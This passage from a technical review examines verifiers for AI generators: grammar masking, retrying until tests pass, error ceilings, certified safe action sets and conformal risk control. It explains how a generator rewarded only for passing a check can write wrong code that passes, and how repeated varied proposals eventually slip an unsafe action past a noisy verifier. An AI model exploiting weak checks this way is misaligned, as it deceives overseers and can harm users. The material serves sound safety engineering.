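The verifier helped every model when it handled only failed programs, but made all of them worse when it handled every program. Biagiola and colleagues attributed the harm to false rejections. The verifier rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compilable programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without the check.

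Many programmers call a function near the top of a file and define it further down. TypeScript allows this, but the verifier does not. In one task, the model had written `is`, the start of `isPalindrome`, a function it would have defined later. The verifier blocked that name, so the model wrote `isNaN` instead, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other runs, the same substitution led the model to repeat itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

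For Qwen2.5 32B, about seven points of the ten-point loss came from programs that did not compile, mostly because generation ran out of time or tokens or because the verifier crashed. The other three came from programs that compiled but failed their tests.

Developers can also train the generator to write programs that the verifier accepts. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 32B for doing this, and its score with the check rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it achieved without the check. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap nearly closed, but only because the score without the check fell by three points. The reward depended only on whether the verifier accepted a program, so the model could earn it with code that did the wrong thing.

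To see what happens without false rejections, Biagiola and colleagues tested TOML, a configuration file format simple enough to write a complete grammar for. With this grammar, the share of files that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. A newer model with 80 billion parameters stayed at 62.5% because it almost never made grammatical mistakes for the check to fix.

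They then made the grammar slightly too strict by forbidding the optional space before an equals sign. The space doesn't change a file's meaning, but the 80-billion-parameter model's score fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, and nearly all its runs ended at the time or token limit. Qwen2.5 32B lost less than two points. How much a false rejection lowers a model's score therefore depends on whether the model can recover from it, which is hard to predict from the rule alone.

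### How masking changes the model's choices

Masking can distort the output even when the verifier makes no false rejections. Suppose a model starts 90% of its outputs with A and 10% with B. Of the outputs that start with A, 1% are valid, compared with 90% of those that start with B. In 1,000 unchecked outputs, 9 of the 900 that start with A are valid, and 90 of the 100 that start with B are valid. So only 9 of the 99 valid outputs, about 9%, start with A.

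With masking, the verifier allows both A and B at the first step because both can lead to a valid output. The model still chooses A 90% of the time, so the verifier then has to force it into one of the rare valid endings. Every output is valid, but most have low probability under the unmasked model.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, write the correct probability of a next token as

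corrected probability ∝ P × c,

where P is the model's own probability for the token and c is the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would produce a valid output. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. In the example, A gets 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which again gives A about 9%. Masking in effect treats every c above zero as 1.

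Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a grammar that accepts the string 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1, for 17 strings in all. If a model has no preference among binary strings, each of the 17 should appear one time in 17. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) points out that masking instead produces 00000 half the time, because half the outputs start with 0 and can then continue only one way. Park and colleagues asked the model Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1. It complied about 90% of the time without the grammar and 30% of the time with it.

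This is consistent with Oh and colleagues' proof that a perfect safety filter does not reduce a robot's eventual performance. Their robot trains with the filter in place, so it learns which early moves lead to poor results later. A language model that is paired with the verifier only after training has had no chance to learn that A is a bad start.

### Correcting the distortion

Calculating c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible ending, which is impractical. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, estimates it from earlier outputs. It begins with ordinary masking, so every c that isn't zero counts as 1. After each output, it works backward through the text and lowers its estimates to account for the probability of the tokens the verifier masked.

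Suppose the first output in the example starts with A, and the verifier then masks tokens holding 99% of the probability. ASAp lowers its estimate of c for A from 1 to 0.01. For the next output, the weight is 0.009 for A and 0.1 for B, which is still untested, so the chance of starting with A falls from 90% to about 8%. Once an output has started with B, the estimate for B falls to 0.9 and the chance of A settles at 9%. The estimates never fall below the true values, and Park and colleagues prove that they converge on them.

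ASAp can take a very long time to converge. Park and colleagues generated 2,000 outputs for each of 36 problems, and on some the distribution had barely improved by the end. On one task, which asked for a short program to manipulate text, 1,588 of ASAp's outputs were correct, compared with 12 from ordinary masking. On another, ASAp got 69 right and masking got 363, because masking's distortion happened to favour a likely answer. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp is slow because it has to encounter each error before it can correct for it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with output length. When errors are common and varied, ASAp is about as slow as rejection sampling.

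Later methods aim to make corrections with less computation. *GrammarRL* (2026) does the extra computation during training, using reinforcement learning to adapt the generator to the grammar. A frozen copy of a model scores each output by how likely the output is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from the output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this improved on ordinary masking by an average of 9.8 points without adding computation at runtime. On two of the tasks, it matched or beat sampling methods that generated ten times as much text.

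### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

Most constrained decoding in commercial systems enforces a data format, usually JSON, rather than a programming language. JSON arranges information in named fields so that other software can read it. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in such formats, and many researchers attributed the drop to distortion from masking.

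Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of masking from the effect of asking for a format. They gave six open-weight models problems in mathematics, science and logic. The models scored an average of 61.5% when they answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when a grammar also enforced it. More than two thirds of the loss therefore came from asking for a format. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2%.

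Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, did very badly when a grammar enforced a format other than JSON. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 59 points with XML, and it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training had covered enforcement only for JSON.

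Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, got a very different result for Claude Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the prompt asked for JSON. It scored 80.7% when the prompt asked for the same details in ordinary prose, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the drop. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% either way.

The two studies asked for different kinds of JSON. Lee and colleagues' format had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's had fields for the problem, the known values, the approach and a check on each step, and Haiku often ran out of tokens before it finished. GPT-4o mini still lost 28 points when Fan gave it four times as many tokens, so token limits don't fully explain the drop. Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning when a model is near the limit of its ability. But Haiku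 and Sonnet were equally accurate without JSON, so accuracy alone doesn't show which models are near that limit.

There is also evidence that formats do little harm, or even help. Fan cites Yuan and colleagues (2026), who found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. When the answer must be in a formal language, enforcing the grammar can make more answers correct, because a malformed answer is always wrong.

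### Reasoning first, checking afterwards

A model can avoid much of the loss by working out its answer before the constraint applies. Lee and colleagues let models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second step. Accuracy was significantly higher than with the one-step method in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly lower in 2, but the two-step method requires running the model twice. In Fan's tests, reasoning first and formatting later raised Haiku's accuracy from 54% to 82%.

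*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason why this works. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer with its first token, after a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Some problems need more steps than that. The paper proves that, under such a grammar, no model of the usual kind can decide in general whether a network of one-way streets contains a route between two places, unless two classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be different are the same. This limit no longer applies if the grammar allows reasoning before the answer. The proof covers only grammars with a finite number of possible answers, so it does not apply directly to programming languages.

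Their method, CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, such as `<<`. The verifier then applies the grammar until the closing marker, `>>`, after which the model may write freely again. They tested nine models on word problems whose answers were formulas:

- Qwen2.5-Math 7B solved 29% when it reasoned freely with no check, 29% when the grammar applied throughout, and 38% with CRANE.
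- All nine models did best with CRANE, by 2 to 10 points over free reasoning with no check.

On a second task, translating arguments into formal logic, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32% with no check, 39% with the grammar enforced throughout and 46% with CRANE.

The verifier checks only the text between the markers, so if the model never writes the opening marker, nothing is checked. That is acceptable when other software uses only the marked text. It would not be enough for a policy about what a user may read, because the unchecked reasoning could violate that policy.

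### Programs that compile and are still wrong

Even a perfect type check enforces only the type rules. In Biagiola and colleagues' study, 92% of the HumanEval programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without any check compiled, but only 36% passed their tests. For Qwen2.5 32B, the figures were 98% and 82%. Most of the programs that failed had compiled, so a type checker would not have blocked them.

Some of these errors are simple to describe but fall outside the grammar. For example, a TOML file must not define the same key twice, but the complete grammar did not include that rule, and duplicate keys caused 66 of the 102 errors that Qwen2.5 32B made with that grammar. A designer could add a rule about duplicates, but it is much harder to write a token-by-token rule that ensures a function finds palindromes correctly, so developers usually run the finished program on test cases instead.

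## Models that retry until a checker accepts

When a finished program fails its test cases, the simplest fallback is to ask the model for another one and repeat until one passes. Researchers call this *resampling*. It might let a cheap model match an expensive one just by trying more often. A sound verifier, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts only correct answers, so resampling works as long as the model sometimes writes one. Ordinary tests are not sound, because a wrong program can pass every case they include.

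Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the consequences on HumanEval and MBPP, the two collections of short programming tasks that Mündler and colleagues also used. They used each collection's original tests as the verifier and judged whether programs were actually correct by an extended version with many more tests. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

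Some of the wrongly accepted programs contained simple mistakes. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and the model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also cut off everything after the decimal point. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. Another program sorted a list of number words correctly but dropped any word that appeared twice.

### The ceiling

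Let p be the share of a model's programs that are correct, and f the share of its wrong programs that pass the tests. Suppose for now that every correct program passes. An attempt then produces an accepted correct program with probability p and an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. If the tests reject the attempt, the next one has the same odds. The share of accepted programs that are correct is therefore

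p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If p is 0.2 and f is 0.1, a hundred attempts produce on average 20 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, of which 8 pass. The user gets a correct program in 20 of 28 cases, or about 71%, and allowing more retries does not raise that figure.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact result for a limited number of attempts. Write s for the chance that the tests accept a single attempt, here 0.28. The chance of ending with a correct program after at most N attempts is (p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), which gives these outcomes:

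| Attempts allowed | Correct program | Wrong program | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| 3 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 10 | 69% | 28% | 4% |
| Unlimited | 71% | 29% | 0% |

Retrying produces answers where there would have been none, but the ratio of right to wrong answers stays the same. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same result for models that reason in steps. If the check is fixed, the error rate among accepted steps does not depend on the maximum number of retries. Whether retrying helps the user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A user who can spot and discard bad programs gains a lot from the extra attempts, but one who installs whatever passes gets more than three times as many faulty programs as with a single attempt.

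Stroebl and colleagues regard false rejections as a smaller problem, since the model can always try again. The delay is a smaller problem, but false rejections also lower the ceiling if f stays the same, because each correct program the verifier blocks gives the model another chance to submit a wrong one that passes. Suppose the tests block half of the correct programs. Out of a hundred attempts, they then accept 10 correct programs and still accept 8 wrong ones, so the ceiling falls from 71% to 56%.

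### Stricter thresholds

Many verifiers produce a score instead of a verdict, and the designer chooses how high the score must be to pass. A stricter threshold lowers f, but it also lowers the share of correct answers that pass. The ceiling depends on the ratio between the two. If p is 0.2, the ceiling is again 71% when correct answers are ten times as likely to pass as wrong ones, and 96% when they are a hundred times as likely.

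Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) work out in *ROC-n-reroll* how much raising the threshold can improve accuracy. As the threshold rises, the model needs more attempts, and accuracy approaches a limit set by the ratio of correct to wrong answers among the very highest scores. If a few wrong answers score as high as the best correct ones, no threshold separates them. *Best-of-N*, which draws a fixed number of answers and keeps the one with the highest score, leads to the same limit. For the same average number of attempts, retrying until an answer clears the threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-N, provided that raising the threshold always improves the ratio.

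They also prove that a trial with few attempts cannot predict the limit. Accuracy at low thresholds depends on how the verifier treats plainly bad answers, while the limit depends on how it treats the most convincing bad ones, and a verifier can handle one kind well and the other badly. On one school mathematics problem, several verifiers gave almost identical results with up to three samples and then diverged. A developer who tests a system with three retries therefore cannot tell from that test how accurate it will be when released with a hundred.

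### Weak models, strong models and the same tests

The ceiling means that retrying cannot always make a weak model as accurate as a strong one. No number of retries is enough if the strong model's first attempts are correct more often than the weak model's accepted programs. Stroebl and colleagues found that this was true of several models compared with GPT-4o. The models they tested, which also included the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Command families, are now outdated, but the condition applies to any pair of models. The gap came largely from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would narrow it.

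Stroebl and colleagues describe weaker models as producing false positives at higher rates, meaning that a larger share of their accepted programs are wrong. Iyengar used their published data for 17 models on HumanEval to calculate the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests. This share was 1.5% for a small model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can hold because the two rates have different denominators.

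Suppose the small model is right 10% of the time and the large one 85%. In 1,000 attempts, about 14 of the small model's 900 wrong programs pass the tests, along with its 100 correct ones, so its ceiling is 88%. About 46 of the large model's 150 wrong programs pass, along with its 850 correct ones, so its ceiling is 95%. The small model's ceiling is lower because it is so rarely right, even though the tests catch nearly all of its mistakes.

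The 31% also shows how much m in the t/m calculation can change when only the generator changes. Here m rose about twentyfold, even though the new generator was better, likely because a strong model's remaining errors are subtle and short test lists tend not to cover them.

Developers can correct for part of this if the verifier gives scores, because they can adjust the passing threshold, which a list of pass-or-fail tests doesn't have. Iyengar compared wrong mathematics answers from two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. After Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 of 19 did, which is what chance would produce.

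### How many attempts to allow

The formula for the ceiling treats p as fixed, but tasks differ in difficulty, and a rejection is evidence that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple mathematical model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In it, 58% of the tasks are easy, and the language model solves them 87% of the time. It solves the other 42% only 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

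With these values, the first attempt has a 56% chance of producing a correct program that passes the tests and an 11% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If the tests reject it, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. A second attempt then has a 26% chance of producing a correct program that passes and a 19% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. On a third attempt, these chances are 15% and 21%, so a program accepted then is more likely to be wrong than right.

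The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If the harm equals the benefit of a correct program, the developer should allow two attempts. If it is twice the benefit, one attempt is best, and above about five times the benefit, the developer should not use the model at all. These limits leave out the price of computing, so they would be the same if attempts were free.

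In their experiment, Stroebl and colleagues compared curves for four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. False acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, which could benefit from more attempts when the penalty for errors was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

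Allowing too few attempts also has a drawback. Iyengar studied a software agent that repaired real bugs, with a language model as a verifier that estimated how likely each repair was to be correct. When the agent had one attempt, accepting only repairs with an estimate of at least 50% cut the share of bugs it fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some good repairs and the agent could not try again. The agent fixed the most bugs with no verifier when it had one attempt, a lenient threshold when it had two, and a stricter one when it had four or more. This comparison doesn't count any harm from bad repairs, which could still make it worthwhile to check a single attempt.

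### Checking the same answer again

A designer can consult the verifier more than once instead of retrying the generator. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses a system that accepts a candidate only if it passes several checks. If two checks each pass 10% of wrong programs and their errors are independent, together they pass only 1%, and the ceiling in the first example rises from 71% to 96%. If instead a tenth of the wrong programs pass every check and the rest pass none, the second check catches nothing that the first one missed, and the ceiling stays at 71%.

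Language models that judge answers are often closer to the second case. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems and found that a third of them were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. A majority vote reinforces the verdict that most judgements already give. It lowers the ceiling whenever it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones, which happened on 61% of the problems. Overall accuracy barely changed, so most of the money spent on the extra judgements was wasted.

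On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same judges made more varied mistakes. Using nine judgements cut false acceptances by a quarter and slightly increased the number of correct answers accepted. With 64 candidates per question, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points. A designer can tell which case applies by having people label a modest sample and comparing the two factors.

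More recent work suggests that weak checks still limit the gains from retrying. In *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, Rykhtik (2026) gave two small models 72 tasks in Python, a database language and command scripts. If a public check rejected the first answer, the model got one more attempt. The share of tasks solved rose from 51% to 60% for one model and from 56% to 62% for the other, though with so few tasks the gains were not statistically significant. Even if every second attempt had been correct, the models would have solved only 76% and 88% of the tasks, because the check had accepted wrong first answers to the rest. For 16 of the 40 Python tasks, the check had no examples to run and tested little more than whether the code would load.

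Careful tests may also cover only part of what the user wants. In a study by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Their reasons included poor code quality and faults in how the code worked. Their judgement was noisy, since they approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. Still, tests that don't check code quality will keep accepting badly written code however many times the model retries.

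### When every candidate is bad

If the generator cannot solve a task at all, p is zero and so is the ceiling. Every accepted answer is then wrong, so the verifier should reject every answer.

The system in *GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) answers questions about tables of data by having several agents write programs. A language model then compares the results and either picks one or rejects them all, in which case the agents try again using its criticisms. With a single agent, the share of correct answers rose from 39% with no retries to 67% with up to four, and allowing ten brought no further gain.

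But the verifier was much better at picking a correct candidate than at rejecting a set of wrong ones. In a run with four agents, at least one candidate was correct in 204 decisions, and the verifier picked a correct one in 86% of them. In the other 59 decisions every candidate was wrong, and the verifier rejected them all only 6 times. The same language model wrote and judged the programs, so it may have accepted programs based on its own misreadings of a question.

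Wan and colleagues show that a much better verifier can fail in the same way if the generator may keep trying. Take a warehouse robot that can choose among many aisles, all of them blocked. A separate noisy sensor watches each aisle, and the verifier has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring any given aisle clear. The robot proposes one aisle after another and enters the first that the verifier accepts. If the sensors err independently with probability a, the chance that all k tests come out right is (1 − a)^k, so the chance that the robot enters a blocked aisle is

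1 − (1 − a)^k.

If a is 5%, that probability is 40% after ten proposals and 92% after fifty. The robot can get there just by continuing to make varied proposals, even if it is not hostile and knows nothing about the sensors.

These figures assume that the sensors' errors are independent. If all the sensors failed together, for example because of dust in the air, the chance would stay at 5% however many aisles the robot proposed. In the worst case, the errors never overlap and the chances add up, to 50% after ten proposals and 100% after twenty. Shared errors therefore make it less dangerous to try many answers, although, as with the judges, they make it useless to check one answer again.

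A simple fix is to make each test stricter. If the robot may propose at most fifty aisles, a false acceptance rate of 0.1% per aisle keeps the chance of accepting any blocked aisle at or below 5%, even if the errors are correlated. But the designer has to know the maximum number of proposals in advance, and stricter tests will reject more clear aisles. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) finds a related problem in agents that repeatedly test changes to themselves on the same benchmark. It proves that if the changes do no real good, and the evidence required to adopt one grows too slowly with the number tested, the agent will almost certainly adopt a useless change eventually. In its model, the required evidence has to grow roughly as fast as the logarithm of the number of changes tested to prevent this.

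Long outputs carry the same risk even without retries, because a verifier that checks each partial output has many chances to err. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* reports that errors that look harmless at one step can build up to complete failure over a whole output. It studies backtracking, which lets the generator undo earlier steps.

### Certifying the whole set at once

This is why Wan and colleagues require the verifier to compute a whole set of allowed actions and limit the chance that the set contains *any* unsafe action. The generator can then make any number of proposals, since one outside the set triggers the fallback and one inside it is safe unless the set contains an unsafe action.

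One way to build such a set is to start from the uncertainty in the sensor readings. Suppose a person is walking in the warehouse, and the sensors place them somewhere inside a circle with 95% confidence. The verifier allows only routes that would be safe wherever the person was in the circle. If the person is inside it, every allowed route is safe. An allowed route can be unsafe only if the person is outside the circle, and the chance of that is 5% for all the routes together, however many there are.

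The theorem shows that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that holds for any generator. The robot can execute an unsafe proposal only if the set contains one, so the risk is never higher than the chance of a faulty set. The worst possible generator has access to the person's true location and picks an unsafe route whenever the set contains one, so its risk equals the chance of a faulty set. The guarantee must cover this generator too, so no weaker condition on the set is enough.

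The least-restrictive filters for robots fit this description, since they allow a whole set of safe actions in each state. A grammar or a type check also fits, but only for the rules it enforces. A list of test cases doesn't fit, because some of the programs that would pass are almost certainly wrong, and a generator that searches long enough may find one. The same is true of a language model acting as a judge. For such verifiers, the safety calculation still has to include the number of attempts.

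Mistakes in the statistics can undo the guarantee. If the robot's state consists of 13 quantities and the designer uses a separate 95% interval for each, the chance that all 13 are right may be only 51%. The confidence also has to hold at every moment of the run. The simple way to ensure this is to add up the risks from each step, but the total soon becomes large. Wan and colleagues show that a region built to contain the true state throughout the run, with 99% confidence for example, adds a single 1% risk however many steps there are. If the verifier then computes the allowed set by a fixed rule with no random sampling, it adds no risk, and the only other risk is what remains in the design of the fallback.

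Wan and colleagues' work is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how large a certified set would be on a real robot or how often the robot would have to use its fallback. The set's size matters because an empty set would meet the safety condition, but the robot would get no work done.

### What the guarantee depends on

The generator must not be able to bypass the verifier. If 1% of its commands reach the motors unchecked, and 20% of its raw commands are unsafe, then at least 0.2% of commands are both unsafe and unchecked, no matter how good the verifier is. Since the guarantee is meant to cover every generator, including one whose commands are all unsafe, the designer has to assume that the entire unchecked 1% is unsafe.

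Engineers must establish a separate certificate for the fallback before the system runs. An allowed action must also leave the fallback usable. For example, the robot must not enter even a clear aisle if it could neither stop safely there nor back out. Each step therefore affects later ones, because one faulty set can lead the robot to a place where the fallback no longer works.

The estimate of the robot's surroundings must also hold for any generator. Engineers often calibrate these estimates on recorded runs of one system, but a different generator will take the robot to other places, where the sensors may perform worse. If engineers replace the generator and keep the old calibration, they lose the guarantee even if the verifier is unchanged.

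Waiving the check when the generator is confident is a serious flaw because it expands the allowed set to include whatever the generator proposes with high confidence. Suppose an honest but imperfect generator is highly confident in 10% of its unsafe proposals. All of those are accepted, so the false acceptance rate is at least 10%, however good the sensors are. Information from the generator does no harm when it can only shrink the allowed set. For example, the verifier may use the generator's suggestions to decide which of the certified routes to consider.

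### What better observation buys

Certifying a set does not give the verifier any more information. The bound α + β + δ ≥ 1, given for a car passing a van that may hide a child, therefore also applies to certified sets, except that α is now the risk that the set is faulty.

Wan and colleagues also calculate how much repeated observation can help. For sensors with ordinary bell-shaped noise, T readings can raise δ, the difference between the evidence in the two situations, to at most

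(√T / 2) × d,

where d is the largest difference that the two situations can make to one reading, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Suppose a faint reflection under the van gives a d of 0.2, and the designer requires α to be 0.01. After one reading, δ is at most 0.1, so the car must block at least 89% of harmless passes. After 25 readings, δ is at most 0.5 and the minimum falls to 49%. Only after about 100 readings does the formula stop forcing the car to block any. It gives an upper limit for δ, so the real car may need more.

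Because of the square root, halving the noise helps as much as taking four times as many readings. If the van hides the child completely, d is zero and more readings from the same place don't help. The car would need a different view, perhaps from a camera on a lamp post. Engineers can sometimes remove the ambiguity before the car drives, for example with a fence that keeps children off that stretch of road, so that the verifier doesn't have to allow for a child behind the van.

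The same reasoning applies to the person in the warehouse. If better sensors shrink the circle around them from two metres to half a metre at the same 95% confidence, the verifier still allows every route it allowed before and may allow others. The permitted risk is still 5%, and the robot's designers don't have to retrain the generator.

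## Medical answers and proteins held to a chosen level of risk

A laboratory often can't tell whether it can produce a newly designed protein until it tries, so no verifier can check this beforehand. It may have one generator whose designs usually work, and a newer one that is meant to produce better designs but has no track record. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for limiting how far the new generator departs from the old one. (The "policy" in the title is the generator.) The user chooses an acceptable risk, such as 10% of designs failing to meet the requirements, and the method calculates how much of the new generator's behaviour to allow. Unlike hard filters for robots, this method allows some failures. Its guarantee covers one particular pair of generators, while certified sets give a guarantee for any generator.

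### A cap on departures from the safe generator

The *safe generator* is one whose average rate of violations is already within the user's limit. The *optimised generator* has been trained further to earn a higher reward. Each assigns a probability to every output it could produce. The ratio of the optimised generator's probability to the safe generator's is high for outputs that the safe generator rarely produces but the optimised generator would produce often.

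Suppose there are only three possible designs:

| Design | Safe generator | Optimised generator | Ratio | Chance that the design fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 0.14 | 0% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 5% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 6 | 30% |

The safe generator's risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 4%. The optimised generator's is 0.3 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 19.5%.

Prinster and colleagues put a cap on the ratio:

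new probability ∝ min(optimised probability, cap × safe probability).

With a cap of 2, design C can have at most twice its safe probability of 10%, so it falls from 60% to 20%. A and B are under the cap and keep their 10% and 30%. The three probabilities now add up to 60%, so dividing each by 0.6 to bring the total to 100% gives 16.7% for A, 50% for B and 33.3% for C. The risk of this mixture is 0.5 × 5% + 0.333 × 30% = 12.5%. The rescaling raises C to 3.3 times its safe probability, which is above the cap of 2.

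In this example, a cap of 6 or more leaves the optimised generator unchanged, and a cap of 0.14 or less restores the safe generator. The remaining problem is to find the loosest cap that keeps the risk within the limit, without running the optimised generator to see how often it fails.

### Conformal risk control

The method for choosing the cap builds on *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique from the late 1990s that adds enough alternatives to a prediction for the resulting set to include the truth at a chosen rate. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the technique to other kinds of error. One of its examples is a model that marks polyps in images of the gut. A setting controls how many pixels the model marks, and the *loss* is the share of the polyp that it misses. The aim is an average loss of at most 10%.

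They take n images in which the polyps are already known and choose the least cautious setting that satisfies

(sum of the n losses + worst possible loss) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

The extra term stands for the next image, whose answer is not yet known, and counts it as if the model will miss the whole polyp. This makes the method more cautious when there are fewer known images. With 1,000 known images, the losses may average up to 9.91%, but with 20 they may average only 5.5%. With fewer than nine, no setting satisfies the formula, so the method uses the most cautious one.

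The proof starts with a hypothetical procedure that also uses the loss on the next image and picks the least cautious setting at which the n + 1 losses average at most 10%. If the images arrive in random order, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that setting is at most 10%. The real procedure uses the largest possible loss for the next image and therefore picks a setting at least as cautious. A more cautious setting marks more pixels and can never miss more of the polyp, so the expected loss stays within the target. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, with 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing, the average loss was 9.87%.

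### Why the usual version fails for the cap

The last step of that proof requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, which the cap does not guarantee. If the failure rates in the example are swapped, so that B fails 30% of the time and C fails 5%, the safe generator's risk is 6.5% and the optimised generator's is 12%, but a cap of 2 gives a risk of 16.7%, higher than either. This happens because the cap removes many of the C designs and the rescaling gives much of their share to B.

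Without that condition, the search can also pick a setting that did well only by chance. Suppose there are 200 settings, each of which fails independently half the time, and five calibration examples. Each setting has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five, so at least one of the 200 will almost certainly do so. The formula estimates that setting's risk at (0 + 1) / 6, or about 17%, which meets a target of 20% although the true risk is 50%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the usual procedure can miss its target with an expected loss arbitrarily close to the worst possible.

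Their own repair is to assign each example, at each setting, the worst loss it would have at that setting or any more cautious one. This makes the proof work again, but the result can be much too strict. Suppose one of two examples fails only at setting 3 and the other only at setting 4, which is more cautious. The repair counts both as failures at setting 3, for a loss of 100%, although no setting ever fails on more than one of them. Prinster and colleagues instead average the losses first, then require the average to meet the target at the chosen setting and at every more cautious one. In the example, the highest average is 50%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that, before any correction for limited data, averaging first never gives a higher estimate of the risk than the other repair.

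In practice, the search starts from the most cautious setting and loosens it until the estimated risk first exceeds the target. This rules out an isolated setting that meets the target by luck, because the search stops before reaching it. The procedure still doesn't guarantee the target, and Prinster and colleagues construct a case in which the risk is one and a half times the target. They can limit the excess if the losses change smoothly with the setting and if replacing one calibration example barely changes the chosen setting. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) independently proves similar limits, which also depend on how stable the choice is. If some setting never fails, one version of the procedure exceeds its target by an amount that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the excess takes about four times as much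 data.

### Calibrating the cap on old data

Prinster and colleagues calibrate the cap using outputs from the safe generator whose results are already known. Suppose the laboratory has tested 1,000 of them: 700 of design A with no failures, 200 of B with 10 and 100 of C with 30. A cap of 2 would make B 2.5 times as common as in this sample and C 3.33 times as common. Weighting the failures by these factors gives 10 × 2.5 + 30 × 3.33 = 125 in 1,000, which is the 12.5% calculated earlier. This works because the cap changes how often the system proposes each design but not the designs themselves, and because both generators' probabilities are available.

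The formula again allows for the next output by treating it as a failure and giving it the largest weight any output could have. With 1,000 tested designs, this raises the estimate only from 12.5% to 12.8%. With 20 designs, the allowance would account for about 14 percentage points of the estimate, so a cap of 2 could not meet a 10% target even if none of the 20 had failed. A looser cap allows larger weights, so more tested designs are needed to show that it meets the target.

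If the user accepts a 10% risk, the search stops at a cap of about 0.92. The true risk at that cap is 9.8%, more than twice the safe generator's, and design C is about two and a half times as common as before. The laboratory found this cap without testing any designs from the optimised generator. It can also change the accepted risk and recalculate the cap without retraining either generator.

### Accepting and rejecting proposals

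For proteins or text, nobody can list every possible output in order to rescale the probabilities. *Rejection sampling* avoids the need. The system draws an output from the optimised generator and accepts it with probability

min(1, cap / ratio).

With a cap of 2, it accepts every A and B design but only a third of the C designs. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts 100 A, 300 B and 200 C. About 75 of these 600 fail, again 12.5%. It rejects the other 400 C designs, 280 of which would have worked.

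The test falsely rejects many designs because it compares two generators and has no information about the individual design. A verifier that always blocked C as risky would lower the failure rate to 3.75%, but the laboratory would lose the C designs that work. A reliable verifier can do more than the cap, which is meant for cases where no such verifier is available.

The system can also draw proposals from the safe generator, accepting each with probability min(1, ratio / cap). The outputs follow the same distribution either way, but the number of proposals differs:

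| Cap | Risk | Proposals per accepted output, from the optimised generator | Proposals per accepted output, from the safe generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 4% | 7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 8% | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 10% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
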